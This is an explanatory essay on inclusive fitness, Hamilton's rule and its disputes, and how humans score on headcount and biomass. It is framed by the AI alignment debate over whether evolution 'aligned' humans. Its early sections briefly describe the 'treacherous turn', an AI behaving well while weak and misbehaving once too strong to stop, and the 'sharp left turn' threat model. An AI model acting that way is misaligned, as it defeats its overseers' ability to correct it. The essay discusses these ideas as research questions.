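# Inclusive fitness and human success: what it measures, how humans score on it, and whether that will last

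## The question and the biology it needs

Inclusive fitness is a measure from evolutionary biology of how much an individual's behaviour spreads the genes it carries, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Biologists developed it in the 1960s, largely to explain why animals help their kin. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to judge how successful humans are, and they disagree. One side says humans are an enormous success by this measure, because there are about eight billion of them, while chimpanzees number in the low hundreds of thousands. The other side answers that this may change, because people do not care about their genes as such. They want food, sex, company, status and children, and many might choose a new way of getting those things even if it didn't pass on their genes.

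Both positions appear, almost in those words, in the comments under *Possible miracles*, a post by Akash and Thomas dated 9 October 2022 on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument has taken place (LessWrong, 2022). The post lists nineteen ways in which the effort to align AI, or get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, might turn out better than pessimists expect. The list does not mention evolution, but a reader complained in the comments that pessimists about alignment all seem to rely on one claim, that evolution failed to align humans by its own standards. Another comment called that claim ridiculous and compared a human population of nearly ten billion (a figure rounded up considerably) with a few million for other primates.

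The pseudonymous forum user Insub (*All of Insub's Comments + Replies*) agreed that this was true at the moment, but asked whether humans had just not yet taken the "treacherous turn". In AI safety, the phrase describes a system that behaves well while it is weak and misbehaves once it is too strong to be stopped. Insub's example was people copying their minds into computers and reproducing there, without DNA.

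Jacob Cannell, who has written a good deal on the forum about brains and AI, unkindly paraphrased this as the claim that humans are a success now but the success will end because everyone will upload, which he thought absurd. Insub objected to the words "will" and "because", since the success only *may* end and uploading is only one way that could happen. Genetic engineers could also rewrite most of the human genome, or a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill everybody. Insub thought these possibilities all had in common that humans do not explicitly care about their genes.

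Cannell replied that people do care about their genes, arguing that they cared about bloodlines long before the word "gene" existed and still treat adoption as a last resort. Insub agreed that most people would rather have their own children than adopt, but doubted that the preference was for genes. If doctors could give a child health, height and a high IQ, but only by altering a great many genes, Insub would accept and guessed that most parents would too, as long as the child still felt like theirs.

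Neither Cannell nor Insub produced any data. Cannell's point about adoption is weaker than it seems, since a parent who wants a child that is "really mine" and a parent who wants copies of particular genes would both put adoption last. Insub's thought experiment does distinguish between those two parents, but it rests on a guess about what people would choose.

### Selection, genes and fitness

*Natural selection* happens wherever individuals differ, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring, and some of those affect how many offspring survive. Variants that help their bearers leave more descendants then become more common. For example, an insecticide shampoo kills most of the lice on a child's head, but a few carry a variant that makes the poison less effective, and those few become the parents of the next infestation. After enough years, the shampoo stops working, though no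 louse tried to become resistant and nothing planned the change. Nearly everyone in this debate eventually writes that evolution "wants" something, which is shorthand for this repeated filtering.

A *gene* is a stretch of DNA that affects some trait, usually because it carries the instructions for a protein. An *allele* is one of the variants of a gene that can occupy the same place in the genome, the organism's full set of DNA. For example, the ABO blood-group gene has A, B and O alleles. Almost everybody has two copies of this gene, one from each parent. Someone with one A and one O allele has type A blood and is equally likely to pass either allele to each child. People share most of their genes with one another and with chimpanzees, but selection can act only where alleles differ. In the strict sense, "spreading one's genes" therefore means making one's alleles more common relative to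 other alleles of the same genes.

*Fitness* is expected reproductive output, which biologists count in surviving offspring or in gene copies. The word "expected" does some work here. Lightning can kill a healthy woman of twenty without showing that she had low fitness, because fitness is what someone with her traits would leave on average in her circumstances. Absolute fitness is that number outright. Relative fitness is the same number divided by the population average. Take a couple whose traits and circumstances lead them, on average, to raise three children in a village where the average couple raises two: their absolute fitness is 3 and their relative fitness 1.5. Put the same couple in a village where the average is four and their relative fitness drops to 0.75, though they have exactly as many children as before. (Inclusive fitness extends the count to the relatives an individual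 helps, at a discount that depends on how closely related they are.)

Relative fitness decides which alleles gain ground. In the simplest model, where each individual carries one copy of the gene, an allele at frequency *p* has in the next generation the frequency

*p′* = *p* × (*w* / *w̄*)

where *w* is the absolute fitness of its carriers and *w̄* the average for the whole population. Suppose one individual in a hundred carries some allele, and that it gives a 5 percent advantage over its rival. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 percent in each generation, and the allele reaches half the population after about 94 generations. For humans, at twenty-five years to a generation, that is a little over 2,300 years.

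This sum does not depend on whether the population is growing. An allele can sweep through a species that is going extinct, and a population can grow a thousandfold without any allele becoming more common relative to the others. Eight billion humans is therefore an absolute measure of success, whereas natural selection depends on relative success. Which of the two should be called "evolution's measure" is disputed.

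### Adaptations, drives and the conditions that shaped them

An *adaptation* is a trait that selection built up because it raised the fitness of those who had it. The word refers to a trait's history, so an adaptation may have no present use. The reflex that causes goosebumps evolved in mammals because raising their fur traps a layer of warm air when they are cold. Humans still have the reflex, but too little body hair for it to keep them warm.

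Some adaptations are motives, usually called *drives*, such as hunger, sexual desire, the wish for status, and the love of one's children. Eating helped animals leave descendants, and over a very long time this shaped hunger. But a hungry person looking for food need not be thinking about descendants, and a hungry dog presumably never is.

The *ancestral environment* of a drive is the range of past conditions under which selection shaped it. It differs from drive to drive, since thirst is far older than the wish for a good reputation. For the human sweet tooth, it includes a long period when food often ran short and ripe fruit and honey were about the sweetest things anyone could find. A liking for sugar led people to food worth having then, but in a supermarket it leads them to biscuits.

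Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment as a field, used examples of this kind in his early post *Thou Art Godshatter*. He imagined an organism born with a concept of inclusive fitness and a library of strategies for raising it. The organism would eat fatty food only while it believed that doing so raised its fitness, and it would never have invented cookies or condoms, as humans did.

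### Why people who work on AI took up the question

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a score, run the system on a vast number of examples, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve the score. The resulting system can be very capable, but nobody can easily tell what it is aiming at, if anything. So people who worry about such systems want to know in advance whether selecting for a result tends to produce minds that want that result.

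When they took up the question, evolution was the only known process that had produced general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of problems including new ones, and it had done so by selection. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* opens with a short version of the argument from this precedent. The argument is that humans evolved under pressure to maximise inclusive fitness but do not try to maximise it. In the only known case, then, the product did not end up with the target of the process that made it, so alignment does not happen by default. The same passage quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, who expects the gap to show when an AI system's capabilities leap forward. Its good behaviour would then prove shallow and fail to carry over to the new situation. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

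This is why the human score matters. If people have drifted away from gene propagation (the copying of their genes into later generations), the precedent is a warning. If they have done very well at it, the precedent looks much less like a warning and may even be encouraging. But *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that the pessimist's argument also seems to need humans to be winners of evolution in some sense. Otherwise it is hard to see why we should look at humans rather than the many species that never became agents to anything like the same degree. On this view, a large human population does not simply support the optimists.

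The main texts begin with Yudkowsky's 2007 posts on evolution. He returned to the theme in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, and Soares published his essay on the sharp left turn the same year. Cannell set out the opposing case at length in 2023, and Kaj Sotala and Katja Grace, two other writers on AI, published their own challenges from that year on. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

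### Three questions that the debate runs together

Insub and Cannell seem to disagree about three separate questions: how many gene copies exist, what people are trying to do, and what will happen later.

We can count how many copies of human genes exist. Someone has to decide what to count, such as bodies or particular alleles, and what to compare it with, such as chimpanzees or ants. After that, the answer comes from censuses and surveys and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. An organism can do very well on this count without having any goals, as wheat does by growing on more than 200 million hectares.

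What people are trying to do is a question about minds. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* includes a claim that both camps ought to accept: a learning process that rewards some result will not necessarily produce things that explicitly desire it. Most animals, for example, have no idea what inclusive fitness is. No human had the concept before the twentieth century either, so nobody before then can have pursued it as such. They may still have pursued something close to it, such as a long line of descendants, and Cannell's remark about bloodlines is a claim of that sort. A headcount cannot test this claim, because the population could be the same size whether people want descendants or want sex and cannot bear to let a baby starve.

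Any claim about what will happen later is a forecast. Insub and Cannell returned to the future in another thread, where Insub granted that humans are doing very well on at least some measures of what evolution "values", but argued that evolution had lost control. He said the fate of human genes now depends on what individual people choose, and that people are almost powerful enough to wipe themselves out by accident. Cannell replied that these were speculations about the future, not yet evidence, and that all the evidence to date shows an anomalously successful species. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that humans have already failed, but a weaker one to Insub, who had conceded that humans have succeeded so far and was asking what would sustain that success.

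Much of the confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Insub bases a forecast on motive, arguing that if people do not want gene copies for their own sake, nothing they do want will protect the copies once there is a better way to get it. Cannell bases a forecast on the count, arguing that a species that has flourished through so much upheaval will probably persist. Each step needs its own argument. One can consistently hold that humans are a success by the count, that hardly anyone cares about DNA, and that the copies will still keep multiplying as long as people want children and have them in the usual way.

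## What inclusive fitness measures

Worker bees are hard to explain if an allele spreads only when its carriers leave more offspring than average. A worker honey bee normally has no offspring and spends her life collecting pollen to feed her mother's larvae, so any allele that disposes her to do this should have vanished long ago. Insects that taste bad are a similar puzzle, because a bird learns to avoid them only after eating one, and the insect it eats gains nothing.

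Biologists call behaviour of this kind *altruism*, meaning only that it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another individual's, whatever the motive. Rubin's short philosophical book *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) discusses altruism alongside spite, which lowers the expected number of offspring of both the actor and the recipient. It looks as if selection should remove both behaviours.

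The idea that kinship might be the answer is at least as old as Darwin. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have quipped that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In 1964 another British biologist, W. D. Hamilton, turned the thought into a theory. An allele that makes its carrier help a relative can spread because the relative may well carry the same allele. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours the helping:

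*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and *r* is the relatedness between the two. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins, so both of Haldane's bargains exactly break even. His sacrifice would produce a net gain only if it saved at least three brothers or nine cousins.

### Where the rule comes from

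The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Give each individual an allele value *p*, which is 1 if it carries the allele for helping and 0 if it does not. The average of these values, *p̄*, is the allele's frequency. If offspring inherit the allele faithfully, its frequency in the next generation is the average of *w* × *p* divided by the average fitness *w̄*. Subtracting the old frequency and multiplying through by *w̄* leaves

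*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*)

This is a simple version of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The covariance on the right is positive when carriers tend to have more offspring than non-carriers.

Now let everyone interact with one partner, whose allele value is *q*. Carriers pay *c* to help, and anybody whose partner is a carrier receives *b*. An individual's fitness is then

*w* = *a* − *cp* + *bq*

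where *a* is a baseline that is the same for everybody. Taking the covariance of each term with *p*, the constant drops out, and the covariance of *p* with itself is its variance:

Cov(*w*, *p*) = −*c* Var(*p*) + *b* Cov(*q*, *p*)

The allele spreads if the right-hand side is positive. Dividing by Var(*p*) gives the condition

*b* × Cov(*q*, *p*) / Var(*p*) > *c*

The fraction is the regression coefficient *r*, the slope of the line that best predicts the partner's allele value from one's own, so the condition is Hamilton's rule. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) derive the same result slightly more generally, with *b* and *c* also defined as regression coefficients.

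For an allele that is either present or absent, the slope equals the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner is a carrier. Suppose one individual in ten carries the allele and partners are full siblings. In the simplest model, where each individual has one copy of the gene, a sibling has a 0.5 chance of having received its copy from the same parent. Otherwise, its copy is in effect a random draw from the population. A carrier's sibling is therefore a carrier with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a non-carrier's sibling is a carrier with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The difference is 0.5, and it would be the same if nine individuals in ten carried the allele.

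Relatedness measures how much more genetically alike siblings are than two random members of the population, so a relatedness of one half does not mean that they share only half their genes.

If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, carriers, who have a 0.55 chance of receiving help, gain 3 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.65 on average. Non-carriers, whose chance is 0.05, gain 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the allele spreads. If partners met at random, carriers and non-carriers would be equally likely to receive help, but only carriers would lose fitness by giving it, so the allele would decline however large the benefit. Kinship is the usual reason that help goes to other helpers more often than it would by chance, but other reasons are possible, and the derivation does not refer to ancestry.

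### Keeping the accounts

Hamilton's rule applies to a behaviour, and inclusive fitness is the corresponding sum for an individual. To calculate it, Hamilton started with the offspring an individual actually has, removed the effects of its social environment, and added the individual's effects on its neighbours' offspring, each weighted by relatedness.

Take a woman with two children. She would have had only one if her sister had not helped her, and her own help has given her brother two children he would not otherwise have had. Her inclusive fitness is

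(2 − 1) + ½ × 2 = 2

The child she had because of her sister's help counts toward her sister's inclusive fitness instead of her own, as half a child. Her brother's two extra children count toward her own inclusive fitness, also as half a child each, because a brother's child is half as likely as her own child to have inherited a particular rare allele that she carries.

Many people instead count all of a person's children and add half the number of nephews and nieces. The two methods give different results if, for example, the sister has one child, whom she would have had without anyone's help, and the brother has three, two of whom he has only because of the woman's help.

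| | Children | Owed to others' help | Extra children given to others | Inclusive fitness | Own children plus half of all nephews and nieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sister | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1½ | 3½ |
| Brother | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4½ |

In the correct account, each of the family's six children appears once, under whoever was responsible for its existence. In the last column, each child appears three times, at full value under its parent and at half value under each of the parent's two siblings, so the six children add up to twelve. The ranking also changes, with the brother now first, although he has helped nobody and most of his children exist because someone else helped him.

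Rubin calls the faulty method the simple weighted sum and names the biologist Alan Grafen, writing in 1982, as one of those who explained its flaw. If two relatives carry the same allele, the method counts each one's offspring twice towards the allele's success, once directly and once through the other relative. This double counting can reverse a prediction. Suppose one individual in ten carries an allele for helping siblings, and helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases the sibling's by 1.5. The allele should decline because ½ × 1.5 is less than 1, and it does, since carriers lose 0.175 offspring on average while non-carriers gain 0.075. But the simple weighted sum adds half the sibling's result to each individual's own, which makes carriers appear to be ahead by 0.30 to 0.05.

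The weighted sum remains in the literature partly because it often causes no error. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) defines inclusive fitness this way in a footnote and still recovers Hamilton's rule in the simplest case. It does so because it compares two choices open to one individual while holding the partner's behaviour fixed, so offspring that the individual did not cause are the same under both choices and cancel. They do not cancel when we compare carriers with non-carriers across a population, or add up one individual's success.

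### What the measure belongs to

So inclusive fitness is a tally of an actor's effects, whereas *lifetime reproductive success* is the number of offspring an individual produces. That number includes offspring produced thanks to others' help, leaves out everything the individual did for relatives, and depends on luck. The brother in the table has the highest lifetime reproductive success of the three siblings.

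Inclusive fitness also differs from the fitness of a single allele. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay from the debate about AI and evolution, gives the example of a hundred moths and a breeder who prefers pale ones. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, and of the 200 copies, 120 are the pale allele and 80 the dark one. The breeder lets every moth with two pale alleles reproduce, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on a hundred copies of the gene, the pale allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. That is an average of 45 new copies for each original pale one and 32.5 for each dark one. A moth with one of each therefore carries two alleles with different fitnesses, even though it has a single number of offspring.

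The difference from population size is the one that people arguing about human success most often overlook. Relatedness compares another individual with the population average, so relatedness to a random member of the population is zero. Someone who invents a vaccine and saves a million strangers has done a great deal for the number of humans and almost nothing for their own inclusive fitness, since the strangers carry the inventor's alleles no more often than anyone else does. A species as a whole has no inclusive fitness, because there is no wider population of the same species to compare it with. (Total numbers may still be a good standard of success, but they need a defence of their own.)

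Some philosophers doubt that inclusive fitness is even a property of individuals. Rubin points out that in most models *b* and *c* are averages over everyone with a given trait, and *r* is a correlation across a whole population, so the calculation gives the fitness of a trait, such as helping one's sister. We can still do the calculation for the woman in the example because the example stipulates which children she owes to whom. But in a real family, two sisters might raise a child together that neither could have raised alone, and then it makes little sense to ask which of them was responsible.

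### Does the rule always hold?

That difficulty is central to a long-running dispute. The derivation above assumes that effects are *additive*, meaning that help is worth the same amount to whoever gets it and separate effects can be summed. Cooperation often isn't like that. Suppose that helping a sister lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the sister's by 1, and that when both help, each gains a further 0.8. Helping then spreads whenever more than a quarter of the population already helps. Hamilton's rule with these numbers implies that it can never spread, because sisters' relatedness is one half, and half of 1 is less than 1. The rule fails here because the bonus goes only to helpers, and a helper is more likely to have a sister who also helps when helpers are more common.

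In August 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds" and that inclusive fitness has no advantage over ordinary fitness. Wilson had once been an enthusiastic supporter of the theory, but in earlier work on insect colonies he had already come to think that ecology mattered more than relatedness in their evolution. In March 2011 *Nature* printed a rebuttal with 137 signatories, who accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. In another reply, Andy Gardner and colleagues called the claim that the rule needs restrictive assumptions "simply incorrect".

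Birch and Okasha showed that the two camps were largely talking about different rules. Nowak and his colleagues used *b* and *c* for the fixed payoffs of a particular model, like the 1 and 1 above, so their rule fails when payoffs aren't additive. Their opponents defined *b* and *c* as regression coefficients, which measure the average statistical effects of a partner's allele and an individual's own allele on that individual's fitness. This version of the rule always holds, because the values of the coefficients already reflect any complications.

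In the example of the sisters, when one individual in ten is a helper, the regression gives a benefit of about 1.29 and a cost of about 0.71. Half of 1.29 is less than 0.71, so the rule correctly predicts that helping will decline. When half the population helps, the benefit is 1.40 and the cost 0.60, and the rule correctly predicts that helping will spread. But the regression now gives a lower cost for helping, although the act itself hasn't changed.

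Each side was right about the version of the rule it had in mind, but the argument continued. Nowak and his colleagues replied in 2011 that a rule whose terms depend on the whole state of the population has no explanatory power. Birch and Okasha partly agree. In some simple models, raising *r* also raises *c* relative to *b* and makes cooperation less likely, although the rule seems to imply the opposite. They still think that a principle can explain by showing what many different models have in common, even if it predicts little. *On Hamilton's Rule and Inclusive Fitness Theory with Nonadditive Payoffs (2016)* similarly concludes that the extended rule is formally correct but has conceptual problems. Most working biologists use a third version, an approximation that allows non-additive payoffs as long as selection is weak.

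The most ambitious recent attempt to settle the matter is *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) by Matthijs van Veelen, an economist who had long criticised the theory. He observes that it is easier than it sounds to write a rule that is always right. Under one such rule, which ignores the partner and regresses fitness only on an individual's own allele, selection favours the allele whenever the slope is positive. This holds in every case, including altruism, but nobody uses it for altruism because it hides why the allele is spreading, which is that carriers get help from relatives who also carry it.

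His point is that the regression version of Hamilton's rule does the same thing one level up. Just as the first rule buries the partner's contribution, Hamilton's rule buries the extra 0.8 that the sisters get by helping each other. Van Veelen's remedy is a whole family of rules, each containing the simpler ones as special cases. For the sisters it is a rule that David Queller proposed in 1985:

*r*₁*b*₁ + *r*₂*b*₂ > *c*

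Here *b*₁ is the ordinary benefit, 1, and *r*₁ is the ordinary relatedness, one half. The bonus, *b*₂, is 0.8, and *r*₂ is the chance that a helper's sister is also a helper, which rises as helpers become more common. The cost stays at 1. Van Veelen argues that, in general, one should look for the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. If they change, the model behind the rule is missing something. Biologists should therefore ask which version of Hamilton's rule applies to which behaviour in which species, rather than whether the rule holds.

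The journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews. One reviewer thought it might be a big step towards reconciliation but doubted that it would change much in practice, because biologists rarely manage to estimate all the terms even in the ordinary rule, which has few. Van Veelen replied that the field had been sending empiricists to test a rule that, as they defined it, could not fail, and he counted twelve studies that had tried. The University of Amsterdam's press release, *The science of sacrifice* (2025), quotes him as saying that the result closes the debate and does more. It probably does close the debate over the algebra. Whether a rule with five or six terms explains more than a rule with three depends partly on what one wants from an explanation, which a proof cannot settle. Van Veelen himself reports a consensus that the classical rule works in the additive case.

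### Does selection maximise it?

Hamilton's rule gives the direction in which selection will move one allele. It does not establish that evolution "optimised" humans for inclusive fitness, as writers on AI often say, because an allele can keep moving in its favoured direction while everybody ends up worse off. Paternotte separates two things that the optimisation claim might mean. One is that selection pushes some quantity upwards across the whole population. The other is that it produces individuals who behave as if they were trying to maximise something, whether or not they have that aim.

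The population version goes back to Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 proved what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The core of it follows from the Price equation. Let the value we track be fitness itself, and suppose that offspring inherit it perfectly. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, so

*w̄* Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay level. (Fisher's actual theorem includes only the part of the variance that comes from the additive effects of alleles.) For a long time people read this result as proof that selection always makes populations fitter.

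It holds only if the environment stays fixed, and the environment here includes the other members of the population, whose genes are changing under selection. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes an example from a textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick. In a population of bushes that bear plenty of fruit, some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken and die, and the new trees get their water and nutrients. But trunks take energy to grow, and once every plant has one, the trees shade each other and have less energy left for fruit.

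The textbook case needs no numbers, but some invented ones make it easier to see what happens. The figures are fruits per plant.

| Share of plants with trunks | Trees | Bushes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Almost all | 80 | 40 | 80 |

At every stage a tree bears more fruit than a bush, so trunks keep spreading, and the average amount of fruit per plant falls as they do. A plant that went back to being a bush would bear even less. Selection has worked normally and left the population with a fifth less fruit than it started with.

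Sometimes selection never settles on a best type. The same essay describes bacteria that make a toxin together with its antidote. They kill their rivals and take over, after which the toxin is a waste of energy, and strains that make only the antidote replace them. With the toxin gone, the antidote is a waste too, and strains that make neither take over. Making the toxin is then an advantage again, and the cycle repeats.

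Someone who believes in maximisation can accept all of this and still claim that individuals maximise, since the tree is doing the best it can for itself. Grafen has spent years trying to make this claim precise in his Formal Darwinism project. His main result is that gene frequencies are in equilibrium if and only if every organism in the population takes, from a fixed set of options, the one that maximises its inclusive fitness. As Birch and Okasha explain, and as Grafen admits, this does not prove that evolution will reach such an equilibrium, because gene frequencies may cycle forever, as with the bacteria. The result also assumes that costs and benefits are additive.

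That assumption is hard to remove. The idea of maximisation requires an organism to control its own inclusive fitness through what it does. The regression versions of *b* and *c* work for any payoffs, but with them the value of helping a sister can depend on how many strangers in the population also help. The organism then no longer controls its inclusive fitness.

Paternotte gives a small example in which evolution departs from what individuals maximising their inclusive fitness would do. Two players each choose H or L. If both choose H they get 2 each, if both choose L they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Among unrelated individuals, H spreads once more than a third of the population plays it. Adding the partner's payoff, weighted by relatedness, multiplies every payoff in the game by the same factor, so for individuals who maximised that sum the threshold would still be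 a third, however closely related they were. Under evolution, the threshold falls as relatedness rises, because an H-player who is related to its partner is more likely to meet another H-player. The threshold is two ninths at a relatedness of one quarter and zero among full siblings, where H spreads from any starting point.

Someone might blame the failure on Paternotte's use of the weighted sum that Rubin rejects. Paternotte could reply that doing the accounts properly probably wouldn't help much, because there is no proper way to divide the credit when two players succeed only by matching each other. A different formula, which Grafen used in a 1979 paper, matches evolution in every game with two players and two options. It mixes the payoff an individual actually gets with the payoff it would have got if its partner had made the same choice. So even where individuals behave like maximisers,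 they may appear to maximise something other than inclusive fitness.

Rubin objects more basically to the claim that inclusive fitness is the only kind of fitness an organism can act to maximise. Biologists who favour inclusive fitness often defend this claim by arguing that an organism controls the help it gives but not the help it gets. But the help it gives is multiplied by *r* before it enters the sum, and *r* is a correlation across the population. If the organism cannot control that correlation, it does not fully control its inclusive fitness, and if it can, it also influences how much help it gets. Inclusive fitness has no special status in either case. A defender can reply that the organism need only "choose" *b* and *c* while taking *r* as given, much as a shopper takes prices as given. Rubin answers that the same reasoning applies to ordinary offspring counts, since an organism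 that chooses to help is then more likely to find itself among helpers.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* comes close to arguing that we should drop the measure and talk only about traits. On its account, it would be odd to say that a breeder who selects for pale moths is optimising the moths' fitness, because whatever anybody selects for will by definition end up with the highest fitness. Natural selection likewise favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities and pale ones when the air cleared. This is a fair warning against treating fitness as evolution's target, but it goes too far if it means that the traits have nothing in common. Dark wings in a sooty city and a bee's labour for her mother's larvae are very different traits, and the same calculation accounts for both.

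The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a more modest claim for inclusive fitness, one that Rubin finds appealing. He suggests that it is a stable standard of improvement over the medium term, provided that evolution proceeds by small steps. Complex adaptations mostly build up through many small, successive mutations. For example, one mutation might make a bird better at finding food for itself. A later one might make it share some of that food with its siblings, which lowers the number of offspring it has through its own efforts, and a third might make that reduction smaller. The first and third may do nothing for the siblings, but all three raise the bird's inclusive fitness.

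For humans, this would mean that each step in the evolution of a drive such as parental love probably raised the inclusive fitness of those who had it, compared with others living at the same time under the same conditions. This claim is much weaker than the claim that evolution produced a creature that maximises its inclusive fitness, and it leaves open what happens when the conditions change.

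## How humans score, and by which standard

In 2023 Jacob Cannell estimated human success in a post called *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He took evolution's target to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He set the scale so that a great ape species picked at random would have an expected score of 1, and wrote that humans score more than 10,000. In his footnotes he added that humans are probably the most successful mammal species ever, and that the exact definition of the target doesn't matter because humans do well on any reasonable one.

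The number is right. The footnote about definitions is much less secure, and most of the argument that followed was about it.

### Counting heads

There are about 8.2 billion humans, so Cannell's claim would fail only if a typical great ape species had more than 820,000 members. None of the seven other living species has anywhere near that many. There are roughly 200,000 to 400,000 chimpanzees, about 300,000 western gorillas and about 100,000 Bornean orangutans. Bonobos and Sumatran orangutans number in the low tens of thousands, eastern gorillas in the thousands, and Tapanuli orangutans in the hundreds. The average is a little over 100,000 per species, so humans score roughly 75,000.

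These ape figures are rough. *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*, an annex to the *State of the Apes* series, explains that biologists usually count nests instead of apes, and that in forests where gorillas and chimpanzees both live, they can't always tell in the field which species made a nest. The orangutan estimates all come from models. Nine years of surveys raised the estimate for Grauer's gorilla, a kind of eastern gorilla, from 3,800 to 6,800, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC*. Even if every ape count were only a third of the true number, humans would still score about 25,000.

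Another problem with Cannell's scale is that apes are rare partly because of humans. The *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*, from a United Nations partnership and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, lists all seven species as Endangered or Critically Endangered, and names poaching as the most significant threat to most of them. Killing apes therefore raises the human score, although it adds no copies of human genes. If each ape species had a million members and the human population were unchanged, the score would be 8,200, just short of the four orders of magnitude he claims.

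Rabbits have surely increased faster than humans by headcount, although Cannell also thought the human rise was probably the fastest of any species ever. The usual estimate is that a couple of dozen rabbits released in Australia in 1859 had become billions by the 1920s.

### Weighing bodies

Counting individuals favours small animals such as nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Weight is a fairer basis for comparing species of different sizes. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the weight of carbon in all living things. Humans account for 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock for 0.1 and all wild mammals together for 0.007, so humans weigh more than eight times as much as wild mammals.

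Humans look less exceptional next to other animals. One species of Antarctic krill has a biomass of about 0.05 billion tonnes, nearly as much as humanity, and termites have about the same. Fish total 0.7 billion tonnes, and arthropods (mainly insects and crustaceans) more than 1 billion. Humans make up about 0.01 percent of all biomass and about 3 percent of animal biomass, though the animal total could be wrong by a factor of five.

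Members of the same group have since revised the mammal figures, this time in ordinary body weight. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports 390 million tonnes of humans and 420 million of cattle. Dogs, at 21 million tonnes, weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work.

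Over the same period, according to Daily Maverick (2025), the number of people rose almost sevenfold, from 1.2 billion to over 8 billion, and their combined weight rose more than eightfold, from about 50 to 420 million tonnes. The average weight per person, children included, rose from about 42 kilograms to about 52, because people are now older on average, taller and fatter. Measuring success by biomass includes this extra weight per person, even though it doesn't represent more descendants.

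Cattle are a problem for this standard too. A commenter under Cannell's post suggested total body mass as a good approximation of evolutionary success, and conceded that cattle beat humans on this measure, though only because people breed them for food. If mass is the measure, the reason for it shouldn't matter. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, has been extinct for about four centuries. Cattle will keep their large total mass only as long as humans want beef and milk, and biomass doesn't measure this dependence.

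Comparisons with the distant past are less certain. Bar-On and his colleagues estimate that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since before humans began wiping out the large ones, but they warn that the earlier figure is very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes the media and campaign groups for largely ignoring that warning. Still, it seems clear that humans and livestock have added more mass than wild mammals have lost. Our World in Data puts land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, nearly all of them wild, a small fraction of what humans and livestock weigh now.

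### Why the numbers rose

*Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, puts the human population at about 4 million when farming began, some 11,000 years ago. People then were genetically much like people now, so genetic change can explain little of the growth since. Most of it came from changes in what people knew and how they lived.

Humans add to the knowledge they inherit far more than any other animal does. Other animals do pass some knowledge on. Young chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts, and some whales pick up one another's songs. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) therefore goes too far when it describes everything that each generation of other animals learns as lost when that generation dies. For example, bitter cassava contains enough cyanide to poison people who live on it. In parts of the Amazon, women make it safe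 by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. Probably no single person worked out the whole procedure, and nobody has to, because a daughter can copy it from her mother.

Humans also share the care of children. A chimpanzee mother raises her young more or less alone and gives birth about once every five or six years. Women in foraging societies give birth about every three or four years, because fathers, grandmothers and older siblings help feed and look after the children they already have. Under Hamilton's measure, the extra grandchildren born because of a grandmother's help add to her inclusive fitness, weighted by how closely she is related to them.

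Farming came next, and it produces far more human food per hectare than foraging. Bar-On and his colleagues attribute the dramatic growth of the human population to agriculture, the domestication of livestock and the Industrial Revolution.

Falling child mortality did much of the rest. In most past societies, close to half of all children died before they grew up. Today fewer than one in twenty die before the age of five. A couple with six children in the old conditions would see about three reach adulthood, and in modern conditions would probably see all six do so. Nobody had to want more children for this to happen. (Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world.)

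### How small a surplus it took

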